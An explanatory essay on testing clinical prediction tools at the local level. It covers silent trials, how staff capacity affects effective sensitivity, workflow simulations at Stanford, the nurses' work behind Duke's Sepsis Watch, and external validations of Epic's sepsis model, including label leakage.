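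The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original data. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients' scans without telling the clinicians its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

The team first suspected differences between the patients. Those in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted. Adding age and kidney side to the model made almost no difference. The researchers then found that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Putting the new images through the same processing steps didn't help, but saving them as JPEGs and loading them again did.

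| Version of the model | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, images saved as JPEGs | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| The same, retrained with the first trial's data | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

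The second silent trial makes the repair convincing because it covered 711 kidney scans from 202 patients, none of which the team had used to find the fault or retrain the model. The model still raised many false alarms. With 75 obstructed kidneys among the 711, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54% give a PPV of about 20%, so roughly four in five flagged kidneys would not have needed surgery. The team had aimed for high sensitivity because it considered missed obstructions especially harmful.

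The failure is stronger evidence for silent testing than for the claim that hospitals differ. The people who built the model also ran the trial, and the fault came from a file format, not from the patients or doctors. A central test that used JPEGs throughout could have produced excellent results from a dozen hospitals without revealing the fault.

Silent trials can check more than accuracy. Kwong and colleagues found that a new user could get a prediction in under a minute, and that 68% of the 44 patients and families they surveyed supported using AI in their care. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, write that silent trials can also examine data security, fairness to local patient groups and fit with the workflow, and they consider such trials underused.

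There is no agreed way to run a silent trial. A 2026 review in *Nature Health* found large differences in how researchers conducted these trials and what they measured. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some reported measures with no clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. McCradden, who took part in the review, leads an international project to write guidance and wants silent trials to become mandatory. Until there is a standard, a vendor's claim that its product passed a silent trial means little unless the vendor also gives the numbers.

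Silent trials are fairly easy to approve because they leave care unchanged. In the chest X-ray project, hospital governance teams could treat the trial as a service evaluation. American ethics boards can often use a faster form of review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but they still have to decide whether the software counts as a medical device.

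### A performance table for each radiology department

Awais and Rehman have proposed a way for hospitals to keep all these test results in one place. They based it on the antibiogram, a table of how often the bacteria found in a hospital's patients are susceptible to each antibiotic. Doctors use it to choose a drug before they know exactly which infection a patient has. Resistance varies from place to place, so they don't use another hospital's table.

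The radiology version would be a regularly updated profile of each AI tool in the department. It would list the tool's sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and number of alerts, how often radiologists disagreed with it, and whether it changed their reporting time. Where possible, it would split these figures by scanner, imaging protocol, care setting and patient group. A department that replaced a scanner could then compare the tool's results before and after. It could also use the profile when a contract came up for renewal. The hospital would name a person with the authority to switch the tool off.

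Departments without data scientists could start with a simpler process. Awais and Rehman suggest assembling a representative set of local scans before launch and comparing the tool's output with radiologists' readings or another accepted standard. After launch, the department would track alerts, overrides and unexpected failures. They recommend that a small group oversee this, including a radiologist, a medical physicist, someone from IT and a contact at the vendor.

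Awais and Rehman acknowledge that the analogy with antibiotic resistance is imperfect. Laboratories measure resistance by standard methods, whereas the correct reading of a scan may be uncertain or take months to emerge. Because a department can't have experts recheck every scan, they suggest sampling the ones where the tool and the radiologist disagreed, plus known safety incidents. This is practical, but it will rarely reveal a tumour that both missed. Splitting results by scanner and patient group will also leave some groups with very few cases. The proposal is an opinion article with a prototype. It offers a format for hospitals to try, but no evidence yet that using it makes care safer.

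### Different products and local habits

One objection to this approach is that retraining creates a different product at each site. If 200 hospitals retrain a sepsis model, the result is 200 models, and a good result for one is weaker evidence about the others. When one version fails, the other hospitals can't tell whether theirs has the same fault. Regulators have a similar difficulty, because they approved a particular device and the retrained versions differ from it.

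The objection is strongest against retraining, but a hospital can test a tool repeatedly without altering it. Awais and Rehman expect every department to validate locally. They would let a department change a threshold where the product's specifications and the hospital's rules permit, but they think retraining will almost always require the vendor and a regulatory review. Hellmeier and colleagues point out that hospitals usually lack the technical access to retrain a commercial device alone. A hospital that finds poor performance can stop using the tool or ask the manufacturer to fix it.

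For tools that are retrained, Hellmeier and colleagues recommend separate, numbered updates, each with its own validation, rather than a model that learns continuously. The manufacturer would get the retraining process certified. Numbering the updates makes it possible to tell which version a patient's doctor was using, but results from hospitals with different versions still couldn't be pooled as evidence about one model. Studies across many hospitals would show how well the retraining method works, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis alert, and each hospital would still need results for its own version.

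A harder objection is that a local test may reward a model for copying a hospital's bad habits. The Toronto team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, which they say depends partly on families' preferences and surgeons' judgement. A model that predicted unnecessary operations would score well in a hospital that performed many of them. Retraining could make this worse by teaching the model to follow local practice more closely.

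Checking results by patient group doesn't necessarily solve this. Kwong and colleagues found sensitivity above 90% for both sexes, for each make of ultrasound machine and in every area with obstructed cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but if surgeons had operated on too few girls, the untreated girls would have counted as healthy, and the model's failure to flag them would have counted as correct. The second trial also included only six obstructed kidneys in girls.

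The remedy is to judge the tool against something other than local doctors' decisions. Awais and Rehman suggest pathology results, follow-up scans, clinical outcomes or expert review, depending on the condition. Reviewers from another hospital would be better still, since they are less likely to share the local doctors' habits. The same problem is also a reason to keep external validation. A hospital that orders too few tests for some patients may get excellent results from its own data, and only a comparison with hospitals that test those patients more often would show what both its doctors and its model miss.

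## The case for testing the tool together with the staff who act on it

Supporters of the third view want hospitals to test the whole service, meaning the model, the alert threshold, the message, the person who responds and what that person does. An accurate sepsis alert is useless if nobody is free to respond to it at night.

Much of the work behind this view comes from Stanford University and from Nigam Shah, who also helped propose the assurance laboratories. Shah made the case with Arnold Milstein and Steven Bagley in *Making Machine Learning Models Clinically Useful* (2019), a short article in the medical journal JAMA. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, Shah thinks three things determine whether a model is useful: its output (the only one an AUROC covers), the hospital's policy and capacity for acting on that output, and the benefits and harms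 of the action.

Some models do well on all three. In an article from Stanford, Shah gives the example of the equation that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. Most clinics have a standard policy on when to prescribe statins, and statins are widely available, so a clinic can treat every patient above the cut-off. Each sepsis alert, by contrast, takes up a clinician's time, usually at short notice. A family doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* (2026) said that for a practice without spare capacity, a prediction "just is another burden".

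### When there are more alerts than staff can answer

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and sends 40 alerts a day, but staff have time for only 16. If they take the alerts in no particular order, they will answer 40% of them, and on average 40% of the true ones. The share of all patients with the condition who get a response is then 0.60 × 16/40 = 24%. This is the tool's effective sensitivity, and in general

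effective sensitivity = sensitivity × min(1, C/A)

where C is the number of alerts staff can handle in a day and A is the number the tool sends. The fraction can't exceed 1, because spare staff don't help with cases that the tool never flagged.

Doubling the staff so that they can handle 32 alerts raises effective sensitivity to 48%. Halving the alerts to 20 without losing any true ones has the same effect. With a model that caught every case but still sent 40 alerts a day, effective sensitivity would be only 40%, so this hospital would gain more from doubling its staff.

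Hospitals can rarely halve the alerts without losing some true ones, but a higher threshold may still be worthwhile. If it cut the alerts to 16 and the sensitivity to 40%, staff could answer every alert, and effective sensitivity would rise from 24% to 40%. A test of the model alone would record this as a loss of sensitivity. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* (2026) describes this kind of choice for an emergency department tool. The team considered how many alerts to expect per shift at each site and chose a threshold that favoured few false alarms over high sensitivity. They used simpler rules, such as whether the patient had received an overdose antidote before arriving, to catch cases the model missed.

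The formula assumes that staff pick alerts at random, which is wrong if they sort them by score. Suppose 10 patients a day have the condition and the tool flags six of them among its 40 alerts. A random 16 alerts will include 2.4 of the six on average. If staff start with the highest scores, they might reach five of the six, for an effective sensitivity of 50%. It can't go above 60%, because the tool missed the other four patients. Sorting also requires someone who sees all the alerts together. A doctor who gets an alert about one patient can't tell how urgent it is compared with the others in the hospital.

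The formula uses the average number of alerts, so it can overstate effective sensitivity when alerts arrive unevenly. If staff can handle 16 alerts a day and the tool sends an average of 16, the formula gives the full 60%. But suppose the tool sends eight one day and 24 the next. Unless staff can carry some alerts over, they will answer only 24 of the 32, and effective sensitivity will fall to 45%. The same thing can happen within a day if most alerts arrive at night.

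Capacity (C) is also not fixed. A false alarm may take two minutes and a true case an hour, and staff who keep finding false alarms may stop looking carefully, so C can fall as A rises. The formula also counts a response six hours late as a success. But it is too pessimistic when the tool sends repeat alerts about the same patient, or when clinicians would have noticed an unanswered case anyway.

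Effective sensitivity also doesn't account for the harm of false alarms. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use a measure that does, called net benefit. It is the number of true positives minus a weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. The weight is p/(1 − p), where p is the lowest risk at which doctors would want to act. At a p of 10%, each false alarm offsets one-ninth of the benefit of a true positive. The 40 alerts in the example would be worth 6 − 34/9, or about 2.2 true positives a day, before dividing by the number of patients. If staff answer a random 16, the figure is about 0.9. Singh and colleagues call the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with its actual resources the *realized* net benefit.

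### How a workflow simulation runs

Queues, delays and day-to-day variation are easier to handle in a simulation. Michael Wornow and colleagues at Stanford built APLUS, an open-source program that sends simulated patients through a clinic's workflow and adds up their outcomes. *Tutorial (PAD)* demonstrates APLUS on screening for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs. About half of patients with the disease have no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. Doctors can check for it with the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm.

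The first input is a file of patients, each with a true disease status, a test result and a risk score from each model. The tutorial uses 4,452 patients and simulates 500 days, with an average of 35 clinic visits a day. The user then describes the workflow as a series of steps, with a rule or a probability for moving from one to the next. In one version, a score above the threshold triggers an alert, which the doctor reads 80% of the time. After reading it, the doctor orders the test 95% of the time. Patients with mildly abnormal results get medication straight away, while those with worse results are referred to a specialist, and 80% of them follow up on the referral. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 61%, so almost four in ten flagged patients who need a specialist drop out before joining the queue.

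In the tutorial's settings, the specialist can see only six patients a week, two each on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Patients give up if they haven't been seen after 30 days. If doctors sent the specialist ten patients a week, the queue would grow by four a week until waits reached 30 days and patients began to leave untreated.

The last input is a value, or utility, for each way a patient's path can end. APLUS multiplies a patient's remaining years of life by a number that reflects their quality:

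| | Untreated | Medication | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| Moderate disease | 0.85 | 0.9 | not applicable |
| Severe disease | 0.6 | not applicable | 0.68 |

Medication adds 0.05 for a patient with moderate disease and subtracts 0.05 for a healthy person, so one unnecessary prescription cancels out one useful one. The program averages these values over all patients and repeats the run for different thresholds and staffing levels. It reports how much of the possible benefit the clinic achieves, where 0% means treating nobody and 100% means using the same model with unlimited staff.

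Stanford ran this simulation for its own clinics (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024, *Standing on FURM ground*). The simulation compared alerts to individual doctors with a central team of nurses who reviewed each day's scores and referred patients directly. When the specialist could see two patients a day, there was no further benefit if the nurses followed up more than three, so a manager could staff for three however many patients the model flagged. When the nurses worked down from the highest scores, the benefit was similar for all three models, even though their AUROCs were 0.81, 0.91 and 0.96.

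Accuracy mattered more when the alerts went to doctors. The best model beat referring everyone only if doctors read more than 40% of their alerts. Below that, the specialist had enough free slots that it hardly mattered which patients filled them.

The comparison probably makes the nurses look better than they would in practice, because in the simulation doctors sometimes ignored alerts at random, but nurses never did. Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that nurses can suffer from alert fatigue too. The simulated specialist also always chose the best treatment.

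An earlier Stanford study, *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020), shows how much benefit an accurate model can lose this way. It looked at advance care planning, in which clinicians ask seriously ill patients what treatment they would want and record the answers. A model estimated each new patient's risk of dying within a year, so that staff could offer the conversation to those at high risk. The model had an AUROC of 0.86 when measured against an experienced palliative care nurse's judgement of 178 patients.

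They then simulated 5,000 days of admissions. In the best case, every correct flag led to a completed conversation. The table shows how much of the best-case benefit remained under more realistic conditions.

| Condition | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| Staff can hold one conversation a day | just under 50% |
| Planning takes two days on average, and some patients go home first | about 75% |
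| Planning takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, two days each, and 10% of patients unavailable for other reasons | about 66% |
| The same, but an outpatient clinic reaches half of those missed | 76% |
| The same, but the clinic reaches all of those missed | 90.5% |

The simulation also compared two ways to spend money. Adding an outpatient clinic that reached half of the missed patients helped more than adding capacity for one extra hospital conversation a day, whatever the starting capacity. Managers could not have learned this from an accuracy test.

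The true losses may well be larger, because Jung and colleagues limited only the number of correct flags that staff could act on each day. False alarms did not count toward that limit, but on a real ward, talking with a wrongly flagged patient leaves less time for the others.

Other researchers have also modelled how a tool is used as well as how accurate it is. Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel at the University of California, Los Angeles, simulated a clinician choosing patients over time with the help of a readmission model (*A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*). Taseen and Ethier in Quebec compared four models that could prompt doctors to discuss end-of-life care (*Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, 2021). Taseen and Ethier recommend this kind of analysis as a routine step before launch.

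### From a simulation to a decision

Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, made simulation part of a wider review called a FURM assessment, short for Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models. Callahan and colleagues say that every AI system proposed there must go through one. The first stage uses a simulation, a financial projection and interviews about ethical problems to assess whether the project is worth doing. The second covers the technical work and who is responsible for the project, including someone from the clinical service, a budget holder and someone who runs the software. The third covers plans for a silent run, a "loud" run in which staff respond, monitoring, and the conditions for updating or retiring the tool.

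Of the first six tools that Stanford assessed, two moved into implementation.

| Proposed tool | Patients affected a year | Projected finances | Moved ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral artery disease | about 1,400 | Self-sustaining | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from existing scans | about 5,800 | Self-sustaining | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs outside support | No |
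| Finding heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs outside support | No |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Self-sustaining | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |

The decisions about the heart-attack and cancer tools depended on cost and benefit, not on the models' accuracy. The heart-attack tool would have helped too few patients to justify its cost. The cancer tool needed full-time nurses to contact patients, which was too expensive for the three types of cancer it covered, though extending it to other cancers might have changed the result.

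The assessment of the artery tool also found that a large part of the projected profit came from tests on patients whom the model had wrongly flagged, which gives a hospital less reason to reduce false alarms. The assessors warned that insurers might object.

This is useful evidence that a whole-service review can change what a hospital does, but it can't show that the decisions were right, because nobody knows how the four other tools would have performed.

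### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

A simulation treats staff as a number of slots per day, which leaves out much of what they do. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied this work in the case of Sepsis Watch, the Duke model that ranked patients well in Ohio. For *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), she followed the model's development for the emergency department through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. She and Elizabeth Anne Watkins covered its introduction in a longer report.

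Duke's designers had learned from an earlier alert that overloaded frontline staff might be the wrong people to notify. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) explains that they instead chose rapid response nurses, whose usual job is to help deteriorating patients. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, the team worked out the details with these nurses, including some from the cardiac intensive care unit, in the months before the November 2018 launch.

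The nurses passed the warnings on to doctors, some of whom were indifferent or suspicious. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro describes being asked why the system had flagged a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* says that the app disrupted existing power dynamics and flows of information. The nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules to ease tensions, and developed new ways of working that made the warnings easier for doctors to accept.

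Elish and Watkins call this repair work in *Repairing Innovation*, and argue that the technology could not have worked as intended without it. If they are right, another hospital that installs Sepsis Watch gets a model that may rank patients as well as it does at Duke, but the hospital still has to find its own nurses and give them time to win over its doctors.

The studies describe one health system and have no comparison group, so they can't measure how much the nurses' efforts improved care. Elish co-wrote Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), *The Human Body is a Black Box*, with members of the Duke team, so was not a complete outsider. But interviews and observation are a good way to find work missing from the project plan, and the researchers found a lot of it.

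### What a test of the service examines

A hospital that wants to test the service before relying on it has at least five things to find out.

- Who receives the alert? *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers tools that predict deterioration, describes a group that first alerted the charge nurse. This had no effect on patients' outcomes, so the group sent the alerts to a rapid response nurse instead. Another group hired off-site staff to watch them.

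- On which shift? A daily total can hide a night when one nurse covers several wards. Managers can count the silent run's alerts by shift and check them against the rota, including weekends and holidays.

- With what authority? A nurse who can order blood tests may act within minutes, while one who has to find and persuade a doctor may take an hour. The test should record the time from the alert to the first useful action, since the time to acknowledge the message says little about care.

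- What work does it displace? Stanford's assessors asked whether giving more heart tracings to patients flagged by the heart-attack tool would leave fewer for everyone else. A test that follows only flagged patients will miss this kind of harm, so it should also track waiting times for the others.

- What happens when the system is down? Live tools do stop running now and then, as the infection model at Michigan did. If staff have stopped screening patients themselves, they may read silence as good news. A hospital can switch the alerts off for a planned period and see whether anyone notices and goes back to the old routine. Stanford's assessors also ask whether people can deactivate the tool if it causes harm.

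Managers can answer some of these questions by walking through a few past cases with the staff who would have been on duty, but the rest require a live pilot. Callahan and colleagues suggest that hospitals could assign live alerts at random, which would turn the pilot into a small trial of the tool in use.

### Changing rotas, guessed numbers and the size of the job

Workflows change after launch, and test results can go out of date when a nurse who championed the tool leaves or a ward loses a post. Patients and data change too, and recounting staff takes less work than revalidating a model. A hospital can track how many alerts staff answer and how quickly, then rerun the simulation when those figures change.

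At Duke, some of the habits that helped Sepsis Watch succeed developed only after nurses began using it. A test before launch would have missed them, and might have led the hospital to reject a service that its staff would soon have made work. This is a good reason to run a live pilot for several weeks before judging it, and to let staff change the workflow during the pilot.

Critics can also say that simulations rest on guesses, and the published examples support them. The APLUS tutorial assumes that doctors read 80% of alerts, but cites earlier studies in which clinicians overrode as many as 96%. The savings in Jung and colleagues' study also depend heavily on assumed costs. The study assumes that a suitable patient costs $37,085 over six months without advance care planning and $28,613 with it, a saving of $8,472. If the second figure were 10% higher, the saving would shrink by about a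 third.

Some inputs are known, though. A clinic knows how many patients its specialist can see, and Stanford's finding about the three nurse follow-ups depended mainly on that number. For uncertain inputs, researchers can run the simulation across the whole range of plausible values, as Stanford did with the chance that a doctor reads an alert. An inexact guess matters little if the result stays the same across that range, and if the result changes, the hospital knows to measure that input in its pilot. Both Stanford simulations are forecasts that haven't been checked against what happened after launch, and such a comparison would be much stronger evidence.

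The third complaint is that a test covering staffing, authority, finance and ethics has no obvious end, and could become a costly consulting project that delays a useful tool for a year. Stanford's experience partly supports this. Its team can complete only one stage of one assessment a month, and needs clinicians, data scientists, financial analysts and ethicists to do it. Only the simulation is available as software, so another hospital would have to do its own interviews and financial analysis. Callahan and colleagues reply that putting a single model into a workflow costs more than $200,000, so the model is worth checking first.

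A hospital can limit its assessment to what the decision requires. When Stanford considered using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, the team skipped the simulation and financial projection and looked only at ethics. For a sepsis alert, a basic assessment would need the number of alerts per shift, the minutes each one takes, the names of the people who will respond, and a deadline for the response. Managers would also agree in advance on how long the pilot will last and what result would make them switch the tool off.

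Even a good pilot can't replace the accuracy tests. If only 24% of sepsis cases get a response, the model may be missing most of them, or it may be catching 60% while staff respond to only 40% of those alerts. The hospital needs the sensitivity measured in its silent run to know whether to call the vendor or hire more nurses.

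## How a widely used sepsis alert performed outside its developer's data

How much testing a hospital needs to do itself depends first on how much a tool's accuracy varies between hospitals. Some of the best evidence comes from version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, because hundreds of American hospitals installed it and researchers have tested it at about 30 of them. More than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, although version 2 was available by then.

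Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The inputs cover demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations between 2013 and 2015. Epic recommends an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and its documentation gives an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

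The alert uses the same weights at every hospital, so differences in its accuracy must come from the patients, what staff do and record, or how researchers ran the test.

### The Michigan test

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test of the model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the university's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

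At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so the positive predictive value was 12% and staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, for a sensitivity of 33%.

Many of the correct flags would have given doctors no new information. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who had not received timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 stays for each case in which it might have sped up treatment. Those 183 are 7% of all sepsis cases, though news reports often described them as 7% of the cases that clinicians missed. Slashdot's *A hospital algorithm designed to predict a deadly condition misses most cases* quotes a report that clinicians promptly treated around two-thirds of the 1,709 cases the model missed. If so, clinicians did not promptly treat roughly 750 cases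 in total, and the model flagged about a quarter of those.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. It said that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that each health system should tune the model before launch. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

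The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but would also have pushed sensitivity below 33%, and the AUROC would still have been 0.63. The choice of 6 wasn't arbitrary either. The hospital's operations committee chose it for the alerts that clinicians received, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). The argument about the 183 patients is better, because sepsis kills and some hospitals might accept 38 evaluations to treat one patient earlier. Epic's reply also partly supports local testing, since a hospital can't tune a threshold without looking at its own data.

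In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides define sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to the federal government's, which include organ dysfunction as well as signs of infection or inflammation. Under Epic's definition, sepsis that no clinician recognised would usually not be counted, and a model could do well by detecting that doctors had started to act.

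### A test that used billing codes

An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), used a method closer to Epic's own. It tested the model on 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals in 2017 and defined sepsis by billing codes. One of the researchers worked for Epic. The AUROC was 0.73, below Epic's range but much closer to it than Michigan's result. The model outperformed the early-warning score that the hospitals already used, which had an AUROC of 0.62.

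At a threshold of 5, the model had a sensitivity of 66% in Colorado and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 44%, compared with a PPV of 12% at Michigan. Much of that gap comes from the share of patients counted as septic, which was 18% in Colorado and 7% at Michigan. The Colorado figures imply a specificity of about 81%. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a sepsis rate of 7%, the PPV would have been about 20%. The Colorado study covered 15 hospital units, four of them intensive care units, so the higher rate could reflect sicker patients, broader billing or both.

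The timing was less encouraging, as the score typically reached 5 about seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues point out that the model was not running in the emergency departments or on every ward, which may explain some of the delay. Better weights would not fix this gap in coverage, which comes from how the hospitals connected the tool.

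### The same weights at other hospitals

Studies are hard to compare because so much differs between them. Patrick Lyons and colleagues avoided some of this problem by testing the model at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. They later gave the separate results to Patel and colleagues for a meta-analysis.

| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
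|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

None of the nine reached the bottom of Epic's range. At the largest hospital, the model was barely better than a coin flip.

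The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers think sepsis may be hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Someone having cancer treatment can have a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count without being septic. Lyons and colleagues suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

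However, this pattern depends heavily on Hospitals A and B. Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8, but without those two it is only −0.2. Hospital E had a higher sepsis rate than Hospital H and a much better AUROC. Sicker patients are a plausible reason for the two worst results, but the sepsis rate explains little of the difference among the other seven. Hospitals A and B may also record and order things differently from the rest, and a comparison of nine hospitals can't rule that out.

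In a second comparison, Wong and colleagues evaluated version 1 at four health systems that had switched to version 2 but kept version 1 calculating scores in the background, hidden from staff. They used the same definition of sepsis at every site. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the PPV ranged from 7% to 14%. The highest AUROC was slightly above Epic's range, so Epic's figures were achievable at some hospitals.

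Some of this spread may come from scoring each visit as a single case. The typical patient had 11 scores at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 93 at Michigan, because many of MetroHealth's patients were in the emergency department for only a few hours. Patients who stay longer have more chances to trigger a false alarm, and short visits by people without sepsis are easy to classify correctly. A hospital that includes all its emergency department patients can therefore report a higher AUROC than one that counts only inpatients, even if the model is no more helpful to its doctors.

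### Scores that rise once doctors have acted

The inputs to version 1 include orders for common types of antibiotic. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders one, the score goes up, though Schertz and colleagues say that nobody outside Epic knows by how much. This can make the model look accurate even when its score mostly reflects the doctor's existing suspicion. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

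Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They used the highest score in each stay up to a chosen cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier to measure how much the timing mattered. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) as signs of treatment.

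| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before a blood culture order | 0.53 | not given | 6% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row uses the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis. Changing which scores counted moved the AUROC by 0.40, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the nine hospitals in Lyons's study. A vendor could accurately advertise an AUROC of 0.87 for this product, and a critic could accurately report 0.47.

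The earliest cut-off matters because in 84.8% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. A lactate test was the most common first step, followed by antibiotics and blood cultures. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspects some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

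The results by type of order fit this. Excluding scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, but doing the same for fluid orders lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors tend to order a blood culture when they strongly suspect an infection. Fewer than a third of the septic patients had an order for fluids, and it typically came at about the time they met the criteria for sepsis, so excluding the scores after it removed much less information.

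But the model's reliance on orders can't explain the whole drop. Any model does worse with less information, and the typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. On that rough comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop would have happened even without orders as inputs, and the rest may come from using them.

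The figure of 0.47 may also slightly understate how well version 1 performed. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours and so often had longer to reach a high score. This would have lowered the measured performance of both models. It is safer to conclude that version 1 gave Michigan's doctors almost no useful warning before they acted than that it was worse than guessing.

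Schertz and colleagues found much the same in 60,507 admissions to five North Carolina hospitals in 2019 and 2020. Over the whole stay, a threshold of 8 gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 73%, which looks far better than the 2021 results from Michigan. The researchers then checked whether the score had reached 8 at least 15 minutes before the first order for a blood culture or antimicrobial drugs. Among sepsis cases not caused by COVID-19, it had done so in only 19.7%. It reached 8 later in 65.5% of cases and never reached it in 14.8%.

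That 19.7% is nearly the same as the 20% that Kamran and colleagues found before any sign of treatment, although the two teams used different thresholds and somewhat different definitions. An old bedside checklist based on temperature, pulse, breathing and white cell count gave earlier warning, and was positive before doctors acted in 43.3% of the North Carolina cases. But it also flagged 58% of the patients without sepsis, compared with 27% for Epic's model.

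A sepsis alert may come too late to help even if it comes before the patient meets the standard research definition of sepsis. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions of real sepsis cases and said when they would start treatment. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met that definition. If a test counts every alert up to that point as early, the model gets credit even for alerts that come after clinicians would have started treatment.

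### Alerts in two Houston emergency departments

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model while staff were receiving its alerts. The study covered 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023 and used a threshold of 6. Staff got an alert in 4.9% of visits.

| Period in which sepsis counted | Sensitivity | PPV |
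|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours of the alert | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| At any time during the visit or hospital stay | 41.5% | 31.4% |

When an alert accompanied sepsis, it came after the onset about half the time, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The exact timing is uncertain because the paper gives 550 alerts with sepsis in the following six hours in one place and 1,126 in another. The higher count would roughly double the positive predictive value, to 16%, still about five false alarms for each correct one.

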